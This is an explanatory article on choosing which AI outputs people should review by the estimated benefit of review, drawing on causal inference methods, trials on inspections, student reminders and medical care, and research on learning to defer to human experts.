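A decision tree sorts outputs into groups with a series of questions, such as whether an answer cites a source and whether it is longer than a page. A causal tree treats each final group, or leaf, as a small experiment, and estimates the effect of review there as the average harm among unreviewed outputs minus the average among reviewed ones. A causal forest averages many such trees, each grown on a random part of the data. It uses the same record as the other methods and can return both an estimate and a confidence interval for each output.

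The confidence intervals depend on honesty, which Wager and Athey (2015) describe in *Estimation and Inference of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects using Random Forests*. Honesty means using one subsample to decide where to split the tree and a different one to make the estimates. If the same data were used for both, the splits would favor groups in which review looked good by chance, and the estimates would count that luck as an effect. Honesty leaves less data for each step, and according to *Honesty in Causal Forests* (2025) it can hurt as well as help. A forest also needs both reviewed and unreviewed outputs similar to each one it makes an estimate for. If people reviewed every large payment, there are no unreviewed large payments to compare them with.

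Uplift trees came from marketing and differ from ordinary decision trees mainly in how their splits are chosen. Ordinary trees use splits that make the outcome easy to predict. Rzepakowski and Jaroszewicz, in *Decision trees for uplift modeling*, instead choose splits that make the outcomes of treated and untreated cases as different as possible within each branch. One of their measures of difference, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, becomes very large when an outcome is close to impossible in the untreated group, so one or two rare harms could determine the shape of the tree. They consider the squared difference in probabilities more stable. They also penalize splits that separate treated from untreated cases. In a review log, a split on the old risk score would do this by putting nearly all the reviewed outputs on one side. A single tree is easy to read, but Zhang and colleagues caution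 that a slight change in the data can produce a very different one.

An operator with little data could try a much simpler model, which predicts each output's risk of harm without review and assumes that review shifts the log-odds of harm equally for every output. This is the uniform push of the pool-party example. *Machine Learning Who to Nudge* (Athey, Keleher and Spiess, 2024) tried this kind of model in an experiment on reminders to students, where it found flexible effect estimates noisy. If the shift is equal, a review that cuts the risk of harm from 30 to 10 percent for one kind of output would cut it from 2 to about 0.5 percent for another. The model has very little to estimate, but it cannot represent a case where two outputs are equally risky and only one is easy to correct.

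Choosing among these methods is hard because no test set contains the true effects of review, whereas a model that predicts harm can be tested against known outcomes. Researchers instead use simulations, in which they set the effects themselves. *Dirichlet-Tree Allocation Priors for Bayesian Causal Forests* (2026) recommends these simulations as a guide for practitioners.

### Why old review logs mislead

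A company with years of review records might hope to feed them straight into one of these estimators. But its old routing rule sent people the risky outputs. Suppose a log covers 1,000 hard outputs and 1,000 easy ones, and review halves the harm in both. People reviewed 80 percent of the hard outputs and 10 percent of the easy ones:

| Harmful outputs | Hard | Easy | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewed | 160 of 800 (20%) | 2 of 100 (2%) | 162 of 900 (18%) |
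| Unreviewed | 80 of 200 (40%) | 36 of 900 (4%) | 116 of 1,100 (10.5%) |

Confounding makes review look damaging over the whole log, where reviewed outputs did harm far more often than unreviewed ones. Confounding occurs when something that influences who gets the treatment also influences the outcome. Nie and Wager describe a real experiment with nearly 1.9 million voters, in which some people were more likely than others to get a phone call urging them to vote. A naive comparison put the effect on turnout at 4 percent. After adjusting for the different probabilities of getting a call, the effect was less than 1 percent in either direction.

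If the log records whether each output was hard, the operator can fix this problem by comparing hard outputs with other hard ones. The problem remains if reviewers acted on something the log omits, such as a customer's tone of voice on the phone. *Confounding-Robust Deferral Policy Learning* (Gao and Yin, 2023) gives a small numerical example, restated here in terms of patients. Two kinds of patient are equally common and look identical in the records. Drug A gives the first kind a benefit of 2 and the second kind nothing. Drug B gives the second kind a benefit of 1 and the first kind nothing. Doctors can partly tell the two kinds apart at the bedside and choose the right drug 80 percent of the time, for an average benefit of 1.2. A system that always prescribes A would average only 1.0 across all patients, but it seems to beat the doctors because the records show an average benefit of 1.6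 among patients who were given A.

The log may also lack some outcomes. Researchers call this problem selective labels when an earlier decision determines whether anyone observes the outcome. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes the standard example, bail. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail, nobody learns whether that person would have turned up for trial. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists other fields with the same problem, including content moderation and financial auditing. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces the formal problem in machine learning to Lakkaraju and colleagues in 2017, and a similar problem in medicine to 1983 work on diagnostic tests whose results doctors verify only for selected patients.

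Outcome data can be missing for both reviewed and unreviewed AI outputs. When a reviewer blocks an output, nobody finds out what it would have done. When nobody reviews an output, its errors may go unnoticed because no reviewer was there to catch them. Suppose 2 percent of unreviewed outputs and 1 percent of reviewed ones do harm, but the operator hears about only half of the harm from unreviewed outputs. The recorded rate is then 1 percent for both groups, and review appears useless. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that standard corrections for biased samples often fail on selective labels even when the log contains everything the decision-makers knew. Reweighting the recorded cases can't help much if the log has no outcomes for some kinds of output.

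### What randomized review fixes

If chance decides which outputs people review, neither the old risk score nor a reviewer's hunch can influence the comparison. The operator also sets the probability of review, e, so it knows e exactly. The doubly robust scores then have the right average even if the models that predict harm are poor.

The probability of review need not be the same for every output. An operator could review 90 percent of its high-risk outputs and 5 percent of the rest, so that most reviews still go to the outputs the old rule would have selected. It has to record each output's probability at the time, and that probability must be above 0 and below 1. The operator will therefore deliberately release some high-risk outputs without review. If that is unacceptable for a category of outputs, the operator can exempt the category from the experiment, but it will not learn how much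 review changes outcomes there.

Randomization doesn't solve the problem of missing outcomes, so the operator has to look equally hard for harm in both groups. For example, auditors who don't know which outputs were reviewed could check a random sample from each group some weeks later. The estimators also assume that reviewing one output does not change the outcome of another. This fails if a reviewer's correction goes into a template that the AI reuses, or if a difficult case leaves the reviewer too tired to review the next one well. Randomizing whole batches or days would reduce the problem, but it needs more data.

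### Estimating effects without an experiment

Some operators who cannot randomize can find a close substitute in their records. If the old rule sent every output with a risk score above 0.7 to review, outputs scoring 0.69 and 0.71 are almost alike apart from the review. Palomba and colleagues compare cases on either side of such a cutoff, a method known as regression discontinuity, when they have only the human prediction for the cases that went to people. The estimate holds only near the cutoff, so it can help operators decide whether to move the cutoff but does not apply to outputs that score 0.3.

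Differences between reviewers can also help with this estimate. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) considers cases that reach one decision-maker or another more or less by chance. A strict reviewer may block an output that a lenient one would let through, so the lenient reviewer's cases provide some of the outcomes missing from the strict reviewer's. This doesn't work if the operator gives its hardest outputs to specialists.

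Otherwise the operator can use sensitivity analysis to find how much hidden information it would take to overturn the estimate. Gao and Yin use a model with a single number, Γ. Among outputs that look the same in the log, the true odds that a person would review a particular one may be up to Γ times higher or lower than the log implies. Γ = 1 means that reviewers had no hidden information. If the recorded review probability is 0.2 and Γ = 2, the true probability for any one output could be from 0.11 to 0.33.

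For 1,000 outputs from the running example, 200 of which people reviewed, the log gives an effect of 0.20. If Γ is 1.5, the effect could be between 0.09 and 0.28. If Γ is 2, it could be between −0.01 and 0.33, so hidden information of that strength could account for the entire apparent benefit. Gao and Yin suggest setting Γ from knowledge of the field or estimating it from data. An estimate with some bias may still rank cases usefully, as Sharma and Wilder (2025) found in *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources* when they added confounding to data from real trials.

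### How many outputs an experiment needs

Rare harms make experiments expensive. To detect a fall in the rate of harm from p₀ to p₁ with 80 percent probability, at the usual 5 percent significance level, each group needs about

7.85 × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₀ − p₁)²

outputs. If review cuts harm from 2 percent to 1 percent, that is about 2,300 reviewed outputs and the same number unreviewed. If it cuts harm from 0.2 percent to 0.1 percent, each group needs about 23,500.

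Reviews are usually scarcer than outputs, so the reviewed group can be made smaller than the unreviewed one. With four unreviewed outputs for every reviewed one, the first experiment would take about 1,160 reviews and 4,650 unreviewed outputs. That is more outputs in total than with equal groups, but half the work for reviewers.

These figures are for one average effect, but ranking outputs by benefit requires knowing whether review helps one kind of output more than another. That comparison involves four groups, reviewed and unreviewed outputs of each kind, and each group adds noise. Suppose review cuts harm from 2 to 1 percent for contracts and from 2 to 1.5 percent for emails. Telling those effects apart by the same standard takes about 20,000 outputs in each group, or 80,000 in total, compared with 4,600 for the simple experiment. The sample is larger mainly because the effects differ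 by only half a percentage point, and halving a difference roughly quadruples the sample needed to detect it.

An operator may not need to meet that standard. If it must choose one of the two kinds to review and picks the one with the higher estimate, it will choose correctly about 83 percent of the time with 2,300 outputs in each group. If it chooses wrongly, review will lower the harm rate among the reviewed outputs by half a percentage point less than it could have. A correct choice becomes less likely when there are many kinds of output to compare, because the highest estimate may be highest by chance. Counting errors instead of harms would provide more events, but many errors are harmless, and reviewers may be best at catching those.

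### Learning the routing rule directly

With a fixed review budget, the operator needs a good rule for choosing outputs more than an accurate estimate of each effect. Nie and Wager note that choosing a rule and estimating effects are closely related but different problems. Suppose reviewing one output has a true effect of 0.12, reviewing another has a true effect of 0.10, and there is time to review only one. Estimates of 0.40 and 0.05 are far off, but they still lead the operator to review the first output, which is the right choice. With much closer estimates of 0.10 and 0.11, the operator would review the second instead, though the effect would be only 0.02 smaller.

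Policy learning searches for the rule itself. Let π(x) be 1 if a rule sends an output to review and 0 if not, let sᵢ be the doubly robust score of past output i, and let B be the share of outputs that reviewers can handle. Among the rules under consideration, the operator picks the one that maximizes

(1/n) Σ π(xᵢ)·sᵢ, subject to (1/n) Σ π(xᵢ) ≤ B.

If reviews differ in length, the budget can be in minutes instead of number of reviews. The candidate rules can be simple, so that managers can read them and object to them. For example, a rule could be to review every answer that contains a figure and cites a document the reviewer can open.

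If a rule selects 1,000 of 10,000 past outputs and their scores average 0.08, reviewing those 1,000 would prevent an estimated 80 harmful outcomes. The 95 percent interval runs from about 28 to 132 if the scores are as noisy as those in the running example. The best of several hundred candidate rules will rank first partly by luck, so the operator has to estimate its value again on outputs that were not used to choose it.

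Gao and Yin combine this search with sensitivity analysis, for systems that choose whether a person or an algorithm decides. For a given Γ, they calculate the worst result each rule could have relative to a baseline, such as leaving every decision to people. They then choose the rule whose worst result is best. In their two-drug example with Γ = 4, always prescribing drug A could have an average benefit as low as 1.0, below the doctors' 1.2, so the cases stay with the doctors.

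## Trials that compared targeting by risk with targeting by benefit

The trials below concern workplace inspections, reminders to students, offers to customers and medical care. None involved reviewing AI outputs, but as in AI review, someone could help only some of the cases on a list and had to choose which ones.

The trials' results apply to AI review only if the effect of reviewing an output depends little on what else is in the queue, and if that effect varies with risk much as it did in the trials. The first condition holds for text message reminders, but it may fail for review because a long queue can leave reviewers tired or bored. The second depends on what reviewers can catch, so the trials show which patterns can occur, but an operator still has to find out which one applies to its own outputs. Reviewers can also make a good output worse, whereas a reminder rarely hurts anyone.

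Most of these studies randomly assigned who got help, and researchers later worked out what each ranking would have achieved. Suppose a ranking would have picked 2,000 of the 10,000 people in a trial, and half of those 2,000 had been randomly assigned to get help. Comparing the outcomes of the two halves gives the average effect of help among the people the ranking picks, even though nobody used the ranking during the trial.

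### Workplace inspections

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) oversees about 8 million workplaces and, even with help from state agencies, visits fewer than 1 percent of them. One of its programs listed workplaces that had reported high injury rates two years earlier. When a local office could not inspect its whole list, software picked workplaces at random. In *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023) used these random draws to measure how inspections affect serious injuries. In the lists they studied from 2001 to 2010, the software picked a workplace 6,977 times and passed one over 9,164 times. An inspection reduced serious injuries by 9 percent, or 2.4 injuries over five years.

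They then estimated how many injuries OSHA would have prevented if it had made the same number of inspections under other rules. Conversable Economist's *Improving Regulatory Targeting* (2024) gives the paper's figures:

| Workplaces inspected first | Injuries prevented, relative to the actual program |
|---|---|
| Random picks from the high-injury lists (actual program) | 1.0 |
| Most injuries over the previous four years | 1.9 |
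| Most predicted injuries | 2.1 |
| Largest estimated effect of inspection | 2.2 |

Most of the improvement came from measuring risk better. A single year's injury rate varies partly by chance, so one freak accident could put a workplace on the inspection list even after it had fixed the problem. Using four years of records removes much of that noise. Once OSHA had a good prediction of injuries, choosing workplaces by the estimated effect of an inspection would have prevented only about 5 percent more injuries.

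The two rankings probably came out nearly tied because the number of injuries Johnson and colleagues predicted at each workplace varies much more than the percentage an inspection is likely to prevent. If inspections prevent 9 percent of serious injuries everywhere, they prevent 1.8 a year at a site that would otherwise have 20 and 0.18 at a site that would have 2, so ranking by risk and ranking by benefit give the same order. Even if inspections were twice as effective at the site with fewer injuries, the other site would still rank first.

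Injuries were also easy to predict. Among workplaces that the software had not drawn for inspection, predictions accounted for 68 percent of the variation in later injuries. The estimated effects were noisier. In the paper's online appendix, Johnson and colleagues repeated the comparison on the 2007 to 2010 lists, with models trained on different sets of years. Among the workplaces with the most predicted injuries, those drawn for inspection had 0.79 to 0.97 fewer serious injuries a year than those not drawn. Among the workplaces with the largest estimated effects, the difference was 0.59 to 0.66. The standard errors were around 0.3, so the comparison doesn't prove that ranking by risk was better, but it doesn't support the extra work of estimating effects.

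A company whose reviewers catch about the same share of errors in every kind of output is in a similar position to OSHA. If it now chooses outputs by keyword or by last year's complaints, it may gain more from a better risk score than from an estimate of review effects. The risk score is also easier to build, because it needs only the records of unreviewed outputs.

Two problems that could have biased the OSHA estimates also arise in AI review. Employers report their own injuries, and an inspection could make them keep fuller records, much as a reviewer might notice harm that would otherwise go unrecorded. When Johnson and colleagues left out workplaces that OSHA had ever cited for poor record-keeping, the estimated benefit rose slightly. Workplaces might also behave differently under a new rule if it changed their chance of an inspection, but the records showed no sign of this. An injury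 rate just above the cutoff for a list raised a workplace's chance of inspection by about 30 percentage points, yet uninspected workplaces just above the cutoff had no fewer injuries than workplaces just below it. Developers who know which of their AI-written changes a colleague will read may change their behavior more than employers did.

### Reminders to students

Risk ranking did much worse in an experiment on student aid. US students must renew their application for federal aid every year. In 2017 and 2018, the City University of New York and the non-profit ideas42 texted and emailed reminders to randomly chosen community college students. Athey and colleagues analysed the results for over 53,000 students. The reminders raised the share who applied by the priority deadline from 37 to 43 percent in 2017 and from 38 to 50 percent in 2018.

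They then asked how much of the 2017 gain the university could have kept by sending reminders to only half of the students:

| Half that gets reminders | Share of the full gain |
|---|---|
| Least likely to apply without one | Under a third |
| Chosen at random | Half |
| Largest effect, estimated with a causal forest | 68% |
| Largest effect, estimated with a simple model built on baseline risk | 75% |

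The university would have done better by choosing students at random than by choosing those least likely to apply. Those students seem to need a reminder most, and a risk ranking would choose them. Starting with the students most likely to apply worked well, and for large groups it even did better than the causal forest. Starting with students who were moderately likely to apply and leaving the least likely until last worked best.

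The simple model accounts for this with the uniform push of the pool-party example. It assumes that a reminder adds a fixed amount β to each student's log-odds of applying, where the odds are p/(1 − p) for a student whose chance is p. For a small β, the chance rises by about

β · p · (1 − p),

which is largest when p is 0.5. With β = 0.3, a student with a 50 percent chance gains 7.4 percentage points. A student with a 5 percent chance gains only 1.6, and one with a 90 percent chance gains 2.4. A text message can get someone to finish a form they meant to send anyway, but it does little for a student who has left college. Students who had dropped out by the time the messages went out did respond less.

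On average, students had a 63 percent chance of missing the deadline without a reminder, so many of them were on the side of the curve where higher risk means a smaller effect. AI outputs that are usually right would be on the other side, where the same push has a larger effect at higher risk, so ranking by risk works better. An operator therefore needs to know where its own outputs fall on the curve before treating the student result as evidence against risk ranking.

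Athey and colleagues could rank students this way only because they had run an experiment. Beforehand, it was equally plausible that reminders would have the most effect on the students least likely to apply or on those most likely to. From records of students who got no reminders, they could have predicted who would apply, but they could not have known which group to remind first.

### Building a benefit ranking on a risk score

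The simple model achieved 75 percent of the gain (95 percent interval 67 to 84) and the causal forest 68 percent (60 to 77). The intervals overlap, so the simple model's lead is less certain than the failure of risk ranking. Such a lead is easy to explain, though, because the forest has to learn how the effect of reminders varies with every student characteristic from noisy differences between students who got reminders and those who did not. Its estimates picked up real differences but exaggerated them. Where two groups' estimated effects differed by 10 percentage points, the actual effects differed by about 5.5 to 8.

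The simple model takes a flexible prediction of who would apply without a reminder, which is much easier to learn, and uses the experiment to estimate little more than β.

An operator could do the same for AI review. It would train a risk model on unreviewed outputs and convert each prediction to log-odds, L. Data from a randomized review experiment would then be enough to fit

log-odds of harm = a + b·L − β·W,

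where W is again 1 for reviewed outputs and 0 for the rest. The operator would use the fitted model to predict each new output's harm with and without review, then rank outputs by the difference. The experiment has only three numbers to supply.

To capture differences between equally risky cases, Athey and colleagues also tried a hybrid that takes in the causal forest's estimates. Let G be the fall in log-odds that the forest predicts from review. In terms of AI outputs, the hybrid is

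log-odds of harm = a + b·L + c·G − (β + d·L + k·G)·W.

The fitted k will be close to 1 if the forest's estimates are good, so they will strongly affect the ranking, and close to 0 if they are mostly noise, so the ranking will be based on risk. If c, d and k are all 0, the hybrid becomes the simple model. The operator has to calculate L and G for each output with models trained on other outputs, or the regression will give them too much weight.

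On the student data, the hybrid did no better than the simple model. Athey and colleagues then ran simulations that changed how much students' responses varied relative to the forest's estimate. The simple model did well when responses varied as much as estimated or half as much, and the forest did best when they varied three times as much. At twice the estimated variation, the forest was better for choosing a small group and the simple model for choosing a large one. The hybrid did nearly as well as the best model in every simulation. The simple model compared even better when the sample was halved from about 22,000 students to 11,000.

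No one yet knows how much catch rates vary in AI review, so it is unclear which of these cases it resembles. One well-chosen fact may supply much of the information a risk score misses. For example, dividing students by whether they were still enrolled separated large effects from small ones as well as dividing them by the forest's estimates did.

### Customers who might leave

In 2018 the marketing researcher Eva Ascarza used field data from a wireless provider and a membership organization to question the practice of making offers to the customers most likely to leave. She compared targeting by the risk of leaving with targeting by "lift", the effect an offer would have on the customer. According to *Ascarza’s “Retention Futility”*, Grewal's announcement of a prize for her paper, simulations with both sets of data showed that targeting by lift kept more customers.

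Offers can also drive customers away. Knowledge at Wharton's *Why Retention Plans Don't Work* describes a related study by Ascarza, Raghuram Iyengar and Martin Schleicher, in which companies recommended plans to customers to keep them from leaving, but the campaigns frequently had the opposite effect.

Some customers are worth more than others, so *Managing Churn to Maximize Profits* ranks them by how much an offer would add to later profit, minus the cost of the offer, rather than only by whether the offer would keep them. For AI outputs, this would mean ranking by how much harm review prevents, minus the cost of the reviewer's time, rather than only by how many errors review corrects.

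### Blood pressure treatment

Doctors also tend to treat the patients at highest risk. *The High-benefit Approach* (Inoue, 2025), a review of the evidence, describes the alternative of treating the patients expected to benefit most, which Inoue, Athey and Tsugawa tested in 2023. They used data from SPRINT, a large randomized trial in which aggressive lowering of blood pressure cut cardiovascular disease by 25 percent compared with standard care. According to *Machine learning in hypertension*, they also used data from a second trial, ACCORD BP. They estimated how much each patient would benefit with a causal forest.

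The high-risk rule treated everyone with a systolic pressure of at least 130. The high-benefit rule treated everyone whose estimated effect was above zero. The average reduction in cardiovascular risk was 1.65 percentage points under the high-risk rule (95 percent interval 0.36 to 2.84) and 9.36 points under the high-benefit rule (8.33 to 10.44). Results were similar when a cardiovascular risk score replaced blood pressure.

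The difference is of limited use to someone with a fixed budget, because each rule treats everyone past a threshold and the two groups may differ in size. If one rule treated 1,000 patients at 9.36 points each, it would prevent about 94 cases. A rule that treated 6,000 at 1.65 points each would prevent about 99. An operator choosing between rankings for a review queue needs to compare their effects on equal numbers of cases, as the OSHA and student studies did.

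Inoue also describes two analyses of an experiment in Oregon on the effects of Medicaid, the US public health insurance for people on low incomes. The relation between risk and benefit depended on the outcome. Coverage improved blood pressure most among people who had previously spent little or nothing on health care, but did most to prevent depression among older people who already had extensive health problems. Ranking people by poor health would have suited the goal of preventing depression but missed many of those whose blood pressure stood to improve most. The relation between an AI output's risk and the effect of reviewing it could likewise differ between types of harm, such as factual errors and privacy breaches, even with the same reviewers.

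### A comparison in use

*Comparing Alternative Approaches to Care Management Prioritization* (Sheth, Anders and colleagues, April 2026) reports on the use of a benefit ranking in a study of 9,266 adults on Medicaid in Washington State. Community health workers, pharmacists and therapists contacted patients to help with medicines, appointments and problems such as housing. At first, all the clinics ranked patients by their predicted risk of an emergency visit or hospital stay. In September 2024, one group of clinics switched to ranking them by how much a causal forest predicted the service would reduce that risk. The outreach staff did not know which method had produced their lists.

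Patients in both groups came from the 30 percent with the highest predicted risk, so ranking by benefit only changed the order within a high-risk pool. Sheth and colleagues give an example of why that order might matter. A comatose patient on a ventilator has a high risk of further costs but can gain little from a call about appointments, while someone who has just started insulin may have a lower risk and gain much more.

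Emergency visits and hospital stays fell by 92.4 more per 1,000 patient-months at the clinics that switched than at the others, with a 95 percent interval of 72 to 113. Among the 2,845 patients who had at least one meeting with the care team, the difference was 208.4.

These results should not all be attributed to the ranking. The clinics and Waymark, the company that provides the service, decided together which clinics would switch, based partly on how ready they were. Comparing changes over time removes the effect of fixed differences between the clinics, but not of anything else that changed in one group that autumn. Several authors work at Waymark, which health plans pay out of the savings when hospital use falls.

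The two results are also hard to reconcile. About 31 percent of the patients had a meeting, so a difference of 208.4 among them would account for roughly 64 of the overall 92.4. The remainder implies about 41 fewer visits per 1,000 patient-months among patients who never had a meeting. Calls and texts that led to no meeting may have helped a little, and the ranking changed which patients were in each group. But some of the difference could be unrelated to the ranking.

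The causal forest was trained on records of patients who had and had not taken up the service earlier. Uptake was not randomized, so confounding may have biased the forest's estimates. If the result holds up, a benefit model trained on imperfect records can still improve a high-risk queue. Randomly assigning clinics to use one ranking or the other would be a much stronger test.

### Five smaller trials

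Sharma and Wilder compared targeting by risk with targeting by benefit in five randomized trials. They measured risk by predicting each person's outcome without help, and estimated effects with a doubly robust method. In most of the trials, people at higher risk seemed to benefit more, but the estimates were too uncertain to give much statistical evidence of this. In the job training trial, the effect hardly changed with risk. Many operators will have less data than any of these studies.

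The table's last column shows how much more a policymaker would have to value a gain for someone at the 75th percentile of risk than the same gain for someone at the 25th before targeting by risk became the better choice. Sharma and Wilder calculated these values after removing 5 percent of the data to create a small bias.

| Trial | People | Targeting by estimated effect, compared with risk | Extra weight needed for risk to win |
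|---|---|---|---|
| Grants to very poor families in India | 796 | No clear difference | None |
| Job training in the US | 722 | Ahead, but within the noise | Not reached at 100 times |
| Licorice solution for sore throat after surgery | 236 | No clear difference | None |
| Acupuncture for headaches | 401 | No clear difference | About 6 times |
| Smaller kindergarten classes | 3,712 | Clearly ahead | About 12 times |

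Targeting by estimated effect had a statistically clear lead only in the largest trial. In all five trials, the advantage of risk targeting over random choice could not be distinguished from chance. With a few hundred people and a handful of facts about each, any ranking may gain little.

Sharma and Wilder also simulated what better estimates would achieve. They ranked people by their individual doubly robust scores, which include each person's actual outcome, instead of by predictions from characteristics known in advance. Effect targeting then clearly outperformed risk targeting in all five trials.

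That result is weaker evidence about accurate estimates than it seems, because the same outcomes were used to make the rankings and to judge them. In the earlier running example, review prevents an average of 0.20 harms per output and the true effect is the same for every output, so no ranking could prevent more harm than another. About 24 percent of those outputs are unreviewed and harmful, and each of them has a score of 1.075. Ranking by score would fill the top fifth of the list with such outputs. Judging that choice by the same scores would then show 1.075 harms prevented per review, which is more than one harm per output and more than five times the true effect. The simulated lead in the five trials is therefore best read as an upper limit on the gain from better data.

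The findings on bias should be read with the same caution. To imitate a record in which hidden factors decided who got help, Sharma and Wilder removed up to 40 percent of the data, dropping treated people who had done especially well and untreated people who had done especially badly without help. With the simulated estimates, targeting by biased effects still did at least as well as targeting by risk in every trial, as long as all gains counted equally. With the real predictions, its lead in the kindergarten trial shrank as the bias grew, until the two methods were about level. In most of the other trials, it had no lead even before bias was added.

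Where effect targeting worked at all, usually only a strong preference for helping the worst off made risk targeting the better choice. With the simulated estimates, effect targeting remained ahead in all five trials when a gain for someone at the 75th percentile of risk counted twice as much as a gain for someone at the 25th. The weight needed to reverse the result fell as the bias grew. In the trial of grants to poor families, risk targeting came out ahead without any extra weight when the estimates used real predictions. An operator that wants to protect the people who face the greatest harm can give harm to them more weight in its measurements and still rank by effect, provided it can estimate effects well.

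### How good the estimates have to be

Whether benefit ranking wins depends on how closely risk tracks the true effect and how noisy the effect estimates are. A simple model shows how one trades off against the other. Suppose the true review effects have a standard deviation of σ across outputs, and each estimate misses the truth by a random error with a standard deviation of s. Let ρ be the correlation between the risk score and the true effect. If everything follows a bell curve and both rankings choose the same number of outputs, benefit ranking prevents more harm when

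1 / √(1 + (s/σ)²) > ρ.

The left side is the correlation between the estimated and true effects. If ρ is 0.9, as it might be for inspections that prevent a similar share of injuries everywhere, ranking by benefit works better only if the typical error is less than about half of σ. If ρ is 0.5, it works better with a typical error of up to 1.7 times σ. If ρ is negative, as it seems to have been for the students, ranking by even very noisy estimates of benefit works better than starting with the riskiest.

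Suppose an operator has many kinds of output, and review cuts the rate of harm from about 2 percent to 1 percent on average. With 2,300 reviewed and 2,300 unreviewed outputs of each kind, the estimated effect for one kind has a standard error of about 0.36 percentage points. If the true effects vary between kinds with a standard deviation of 0.25 points, ranking by estimated benefit works better than ranking by risk when ρ is below about 0.57. With four times as many outputs of each kind, that threshold rises to about 0.81.

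The operator can use the same experiment to estimate ρ roughly before it trusts the estimate for any single kind of output. It sorts all the outputs into three or four bands by risk score and measures the effect of review in each. Each band pools many kinds of output, so its estimate is much less noisy. If the effect rises steeply from the lowest band to the highest, choosing outputs by risk score already gets most of the benefit of choosing them by the effect of review. If the effect stays flat or falls, reviewing the riskiest outputs first wastes the reviewers' time, and even imprecise estimates of the review effect are worth having.

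## Systems that learn when to hand a case to a person

Learning to defer, a machine learning approach closely related to benefit ranking, trains a system to choose whether the AI or a person should decide each case. Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, trace the idea to a 2018 paper by Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, who objected that earlier systems handed over cases without accounting for how well the person would do on them. Most of this research concerns handover, where the person decides without the AI's answer, so its results need some adjustment before they apply to review.

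### What a model of the person adds

The earlier systems go back to C. K. Chow's 1970 work on classifiers that may decline to answer. If the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and a fixed amount c for declining, the classifier should answer only when its chance of being right is at least 1 − c. If c is 0.2, it answers when it is at least 80 percent confident and hands over the other cases.

A fixed c assumes that the person is equally useful on every case. When that is false, the rule can hand over the wrong ones:

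| | AI's chance of being right | Person's chance of being right | Who decides if c = 0.2 | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | 60% | 55% | Person | AI |
| Case 2 | 85% | 95% | AI | Person |

If the AI decides both cases, it gets an average of 1.45 right. Handing a person the case the AI is less certain about lowers the average to 1.40, because the person is even less likely than the AI to get that case right. Handing over the other case instead raises the average to 1.55.

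Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, proved that the following rule makes the fewest errors: the AI gives its most probable answer, unless

P(person is right | x) ≥ the highest probability of any answer given x,

in which case the person decides. On the right-hand side are the true probabilities, which the AI's confidence scores only approximate. If those scores were exactly right, a person who knew nothing beyond x could never do better than the AI. Handover to a person therefore pays off either because the AI is imperfect or because the person has information the system lacks.

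*Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) shows that this second advantage is hard to exploit. The part of the system that assigns cases has to predict where each party is better, which it cannot do if the person's advantage depends on information it lacks. Suppose a doctor is right for 95 percent of the patients they have treated for years and 60 percent of new ones, while the AI is right for 80 percent of both. If the two groups are equally common and look alike to the system, it estimates the doctor's accuracy at 77.5 percent and assigns every case to the AI. Sending the doctor only their long-term patients would have raised overall accuracy from 80 to 87.5 percent. The operator could fix this by recording whether the doctor has seen the patient before, but operators will often not know which information is missing.

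Choosing cases by the algorithm's confidence alone can still work well. In their study of retinal photographs, Raghu and colleagues trained two extra networks, one to predict when doctors would disagree with each other and one to predict when the algorithm would be wrong. Doctors were less likely to err than the algorithm on only about 5 percent of the images. Ranking the images by the algorithm's own uncertainty identified 35 percent on which it made no errors, and ranking them by the difference between the two predictions identified 44 percent. Some of that improvement may come from predicting the algorithm's errors better, not from modeling the doctors.

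### Training a system to defer

The training data are past cases for which the operator has the features x, the correct answer y and the person's answer m. The system has two parts: a classifier h, which answers, and a rejector r, which is 1 if the case goes to the person and 0 if it stays with the AI. Mozannar and Sontag score the two parts together by the average of

(1 − r(x))·[h(x) is wrong] + r(x)·[m is wrong],

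where each square bracket is 1 if the statement in it is true and 0 otherwise. The classifier pays nothing for being wrong on a case it hands over. A small model can therefore give up on the cases people handle well and use its limited capacity on the others. An operator can also replace the 1s with the costs of particular errors, or add a charge for the person's time.

Computers cannot easily minimize this score. Training works by making many small adjustments to a model, and most small adjustments leave the number of errors unchanged, so they give no hint about which direction is better. Researchers instead minimize a surrogate loss, a smoother function whose minimum leads to the same decisions. Mozannar and Sontag's version gives the classifier one more possible output, "defer", next to the ordinary answers. The model assigns each output a share q, and the shares add up to 1. The loss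 on each past case is

−log q(y) − [m is right]·log q(defer).

The first term rewards the model for putting a large share on the correct answer. The second rewards it for putting a large share on "defer", but only in cases the person got right. With enough data and a flexible enough model, the shares become proportional to the probabilities in the optimal rule. In case 1 above, the shares are 0.60/1.55 = 0.39 for the AI's best answer and 0.55/1.55 = 0.35 for "defer", so the AI keeps the case. In case 2, they are 0.85/1.95 = 0.44 and 0.95/1.95 = 0.49, so the case goes to the person.

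This guarantee, called consistency, offers little assurance about a model too simple to represent the ideal rule. *Who Should Predict?* (2023) proposes a surrogate loss for that situation. If some classifier and rejector of the chosen types could together make no errors, minimizing the surrogate will find such a pair. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) examines whether one loss can offer both guarantees. An operator with a few thousand records will probably care more about how well these methods work with limited data.

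Mozannar and Sontag got encouraging results from training the classifier and the handoff decision together. They compared this joint method with training one model to answer and another to predict whether the person would be right, then handing the case to the person when the second model was more confident than the first. The task was to sort small pictures into ten classes. In one test, a simulated expert knew five of the classes perfectly and guessed on the rest. With 2,000 training pictures, the joint method got 70.1 percent right and the separate models got 62.3 percent. With the full training set, the joint method's lead averaged about one percentage point across simulated experts of different strengths.

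In a more realistic version, the expert's answer for each picture came from a pool of fifty crowdworkers' answers. The expert alone was right 95.2 percent of the time, the joint method 96.3 percent and the separate models 95.1 percent. But the joint method handed 48 percent of the pictures to the expert, compared with 21 percent for the separate models, so this comparison doesn't show which makes better use of the same amount of human work.

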